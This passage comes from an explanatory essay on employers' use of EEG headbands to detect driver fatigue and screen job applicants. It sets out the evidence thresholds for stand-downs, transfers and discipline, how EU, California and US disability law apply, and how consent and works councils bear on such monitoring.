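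| **What the depot tells her** | The alert, the test result, that her pay continues, when she can drive again | All the evidence, the effect on her pay, how to object before the move | The exact allegation, all the evidence, her right to bring a representative |
| **What she can challenge** | The recording and the test | The claim that one night shows a pattern, and the rota itself | Whether she was at fault, and whether the depot may use the alert at all |
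| **EU law** | Permits it | Probably permits it, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | The AI Act doesn't ban it, but the GDPR probably does |
| **California's AB 1883** | Permits it, on the better reading | Permits it only as a genuine safety measure | Probably prohibits it |

#### Why a paid stand-down needs less evidence

The chance of drowsiness at which the depot should act depends on the harm from each kind of mistake:

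probability needed = harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly doing nothing)

Suppose the depot considers leaving a drowsy driver on the motorway ten times as bad as giving a driver who isn't drowsy an unnecessary paid break. It should then give a driver a break whenever the chance that she is drowsy is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. After an alert, that chance is 27%, so she should stop at once. If she then passes the reaction test, it falls to 8% and she can drive on.

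If the depot stops the driver's pay for the rest of the night, a needless stand-down does much more harm. Suppose leaving a drowsy driver on the road is now only twice as bad as a needless stand-down. The depot then needs a probability above 33% that she is drowsy to justify standing her down, and the alert alone is no longer enough. Paying her moves the cost of a false alert from her to the depot, which chose the headband, and gives her less reason to loosen the band or hide her tiredness.

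#### Why one alert cannot justify a transfer

The transfer depends on a prediction about future nights, and one failed test is weak evidence for it. She may have been up with a sick child. The depot should test her at the same hour on perhaps ten shifts, along with colleagues on the same rota. If they fail as often as she does, the depot should change the rota. If she alone fails that often, a doctor should look for a cause before the depot moves her.

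Repeated alerts don't prove that a worker is fatigued either. EU-OSHA reports that 4% to 7% of a workforce typically accounts for 75% of risk events. If 5% of workers produce 75% of the alarms, each of them gets about 57 times as many as the average for the other workers. Some may have an undiagnosed sleep disorder, but others may have brain rhythms that the software misreads. Only independent tests can distinguish the two groups.

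#### Why discipline needs proof of fault

Even a headband that detected drowsiness perfectly could not establish misconduct. Suppose 30% of drowsy drivers knew they were unfit to drive and carried on anyway. After an alert and a failed test, there is a 66% chance that this driver was drowsy, so the chance that she was both drowsy and at fault is 66% × 30%, or about 20%. Even if she were certainly drowsy, the chance that she was at fault would be only 30%, far below the 95% needed to discipline her.

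A file that describes a level 4 reading as "fell asleep at the wheel" could also be false by the manufacturer's own account. SmartCap Technologies states that level 4 does not mean that a microsleep, a sleep lasting a few seconds, occurred or was imminent. The company also states that its system discards all EEG data once it has calculated the fatigue level. This protects workers' privacy, but a driver cannot then ask an expert to re-examine the recording.

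Discipline might be fair if the driver refused a clear instruction to stop. A recording of the call and the vehicle log could prove the refusal without any brain data.

#### What the law adds

In the EU, the depot needs a legal basis under the GDPR for each use, and an additional exception if the alerts count as health data. A duty to protect drivers' safety may provide that basis for a stand-down. The GDPR also restricts using data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, so a depot that promised to use alerts only for safety would struggle to justify using them for discipline.

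Lawyers disagree about whether employers in California may use neural devices to monitor tiredness. National Law Review's *California's New Workplace Surveillance Law* describes devices said to measure tiredness as "off-limits". Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) recognises an exception for safety, and National Law Review's *California Legislature Takes Aim at AI-Powered Mind Reading, But Questions Remain* suggests that this exception may cover driver fatigue. That article advises employers to identify the specific risk, explain how the tool reduces it, and keep the data out of other decisions. A depot that followed this advice could not use a fatigue alert to discipline a driver.

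If the depot did so anyway, SB 947 would separately require human corroboration. According to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026), workers can't sue directly under AB 1883 but may be able to seek penalties on the state's behalf under the Private Attorneys General Act.

### A hiring screen without validity

Suppose a company puts a headband on 200 job applicants and shows them stressful pictures. Its software labels 40 of them "emotionally unstable". Nobody has shown that the label predicts anything, and we can assume it doesn't. The software therefore flags 20% of the applicants who would cope well with the job and 20% of those who wouldn't.

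A reviewer can't correct these results. A supervisor who doubts a drowsiness alert can run a reaction test, but no quick test shows whether someone is "emotionally unstable", and the company never defined the term. The reviewer could use references, an interview and a work sample. If those are good enough to overrule the label, the company should use them for all 200 applicants and stop using the headband.

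An appeal that only repeats the test doesn't help either. If the software's errors are random, retesting all 40 flagged applicants will clear about 32 of them. The eight who fail twice are no less stable than the rest, though the 80% success rate makes the appeal look generous. If the errors instead come from something lasting but irrelevant, such as a medicine, nearly all 40 will fail again, and the company may take this consistency as proof that the label is right.

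Even a partly valid screen would barely help an employer choose between applicants. In the main analysis by Marek and colleagues, the strongest reproducible correlation between a brain measure and a characteristic such as mental health was 0.16. Reviews of personality questionnaires report a correlation of roughly 0.15 between emotional stability and job performance. If a brain measure had a correlation of 0.16 with emotional stability and predicted performance only through this trait, its correlation with performance would be 0.16 × 0.15, or 0.024. An employer using it to choose between two applicants would pick the better worker about 51% of the time.

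The company should therefore not use the screen until someone has validated it for that job. In the EU, the ban on inferring emotions at work extends to recruitment. A system that scores reactions to stressful pictures seems to infer emotions, even if it does so to measure instability, which the provider could argue is a lasting trait. AB 1883 protects applicants less clearly than the EU ban or American disability law does, because it defines neural data as measurements of an *employee's* nervous system.

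### When an EEG is a medical examination

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits employers from requiring a medical examination before making a job offer. After an offer, they may require one only if they examine everyone entering the same kind of job. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a personality test partly designed to diagnose mental illness was a medical examination, even though the company said it used the test only to assess personality. A headband that labels applicants "emotionally unstable" would be hard to distinguish from that test.

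For existing employees, a medical examination must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. The EEOC enforces the act, and its *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws* (2024) states that employers who use wearables for diagnostic tests such as EEGs may be conducting medical examinations. The factors in older EEOC guidance include whether a test measures physiological responses, uses medical equipment, or is meant to reveal an impairment. A depot's headband records a physiological response with technology borrowed from medicine, so the depot should assume that the act applies, even though it could argue that the headband measures only alertness.

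This is a serious problem for compulsory use. The EEOC says business necessity usually concerns a specific employee, such as one whose medical condition may pose a significant safety risk. It lists exceptions for examinations required by federal safety rules, for certain public safety jobs such as firefighting, and for voluntary health programmes. A depot that makes every driver wear an EEG headband may not qualify for any of these exceptions, even if AB 1883 allows the headband for safety.

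According to an article in the National Law Review, the Trump administration might rescind or amend the guidance. That would not change the act itself, which courts have the final authority to interpret.

#### Epilepsy and medication

A stored recording might contain signs of epilepsy that the depot never looked for. Finding them could end a driver's career, since US rules bar people diagnosed with epilepsy from driving lorries between states unless they get an exemption. Repeated alerts may also suggest sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. EU-OSHA presents such discoveries as a benefit, and they may be one if the driver gets treatment and keeps her job.

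The appeal can also expose her medical information. If a medicine caused the false alerts, her best defence is to name it, but the EEOC counts asking about prescription drugs as a disability-related inquiry. The depot should therefore not ask for a list of medicines on its appeal form. An independent doctor can ask instead, and tell the depot only whether she can drive and whether the headband's results are reliable for her. The act also requires employers to keep medical data from wearables confidential and in separate files, so the depot should not store alerts in personnel folders.

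A depot might dismiss a driver over alerts caused by epilepsy medicine that slows her brain rhythms. The EEOC says that a similar dismissal, for a raised heart rate caused by a heart condition, could be unlawful discrimination. Employers may also have to offer an alternative to workers who need one because of disability, pregnancy or religion, such as a reaction test for a driver who can't wear the band. EU law similarly requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers.

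### Consent under pressure

Emotiv says companies should collect brain data only with consent and never use it for "covert or coercive workplace surveillance". But European data protection authorities consider consent an unsuitable basis for most data processing at work, because employees can rarely refuse without fearing the consequences.

Employers can put pressure on workers without threatening them. EU-OSHA reports that the headband's developer identifies the workers who resist most and builds trust with them through frequent conversations and training. These sessions may answer honest questions, but a driver whose manager keeps asking whether she has changed her mind will understand that he wants her to wear the band. A bonus for wearing it also puts pressure on someone who needs the money.

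A practical test of whether the headband is voluntary is what happens to drivers who refuse it. They should keep the same routes and pay, and have an alternative that protects other road users equally well, such as reaction tests during breaks. Someone outside their management should keep the list of refusals, so that managers can't treat a refusal as an admission of fatigue. If the depot can't offer these conditions, it should stop calling the headband voluntary and justify it as a compulsory measure.

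A consent law alone would therefore add little. Mondaq describes an Illinois bill, HB 2984, that would bring neural data under the state's biometric privacy act, which requires written notice and informed consent and lets people sue. The right to sue is valuable, but a signed consent form doesn't prove the worker was free to refuse.

### Unions and works councils

Workers can bargain together for conditions that none of them could obtain alone. Under Dutch law, an employer with a works council needs its consent before introducing a system to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The employer can ask a court for permission instead, but if it goes ahead with neither, the council can have the decision annulled. German works councils have a similar power, and a conciliation board decides if they and the employer can't agree. In the United States, the labour board has required employers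 to bargain with unions over hidden cameras and drug tests for current employees. A brain-monitoring headband resembles both, so the same duty may apply to it, but this would not help workers without a union.

A useful agreement would cover at least these points:

- the exact purpose, with a ban on using alerts for pay, promotion or discipline
- an independent expert, paid by the depot, who tests the headband on its own drivers
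- monthly figures for alerts, false alerts and missing readings
- full pay during stand-downs and challenges
- an end date, after which the headbands go unless both sides renew the agreement

The end date matters most, because it requires the depot to prove that the headband helped. EU-OSHA reports that the headband's developer encourages employers to promise in writing not to use the system against workers. The case study recommends that employers commit to using the headband only as intended, and suggests that worker representatives could help ensure this. To do so, the representatives need access to personnel decisions as well as technical reports.

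### The employers' safety case and its critics

Employers have a strong case for detecting fatigue. A tired driver may not notice her fatigue, and she can kill people who never agreed to the risk. The farm employers' lobby complains in California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that AB 1883 severely restrains safety and management tools. CalMatters reports that other opponents, including hospitals, grocers and local governments, feared losing tools that help ensure safe driving.

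EU-OSHA reports that fatigue incidents at the mine with 83 trucks fell to almost zero after it introduced the headbands, but the case study gives no earlier figures and no comparison with a similar mine. There is better evidence for cameras. Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) found that in-cab warnings cut fatigue events in lorries by about two thirds, and by about 95% when the employer also followed up. The study counted events detected by the same cameras, so it didn't show an equal fall in crashes. The results suggest that human follow-up adds a lot to an automatic warning, and that a fleet may not need brain data to get the benefit.

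Unions and civil-society groups worry most that employers will extend brain monitoring beyond fatigue. The California Labor Federation sponsored AB 1883, according to a California Assembly analysis. Alexander Kies, a researcher at RWTH Aachen University, told CalMatters that he expects employers to start with fatigue and then use brain monitoring for management decisions. Nita Farahany, a professor at Duke University, fears that workers will avoid even thinking about things that might upset their employers, such as organising a union. A drowsiness headband cannot detect such thoughts, but a worker who doesn't trust her employer may behave as if it could.

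Mining workers describe their fear as "get tired and get fired". EU-OSHA responds that the system sends only a serial number and a fatigue level to the cloud. The employer can still match the serial number to a name, so this protects workers from hackers but not from their managers.

The safety case therefore justifies some alerts and paid breaks, but only if the depot has tested the headband and found that it adds something to cameras, reaction tests and a better rota. It doesn't justify keeping a permanent record of each worker's alertness. The alert could go to the driver first and reach the supervisor only if the driver doesn't stop. Once the deadline for a challenge has passed, the depot could remove the driver's name and keep the figures it needs to improve the rota.
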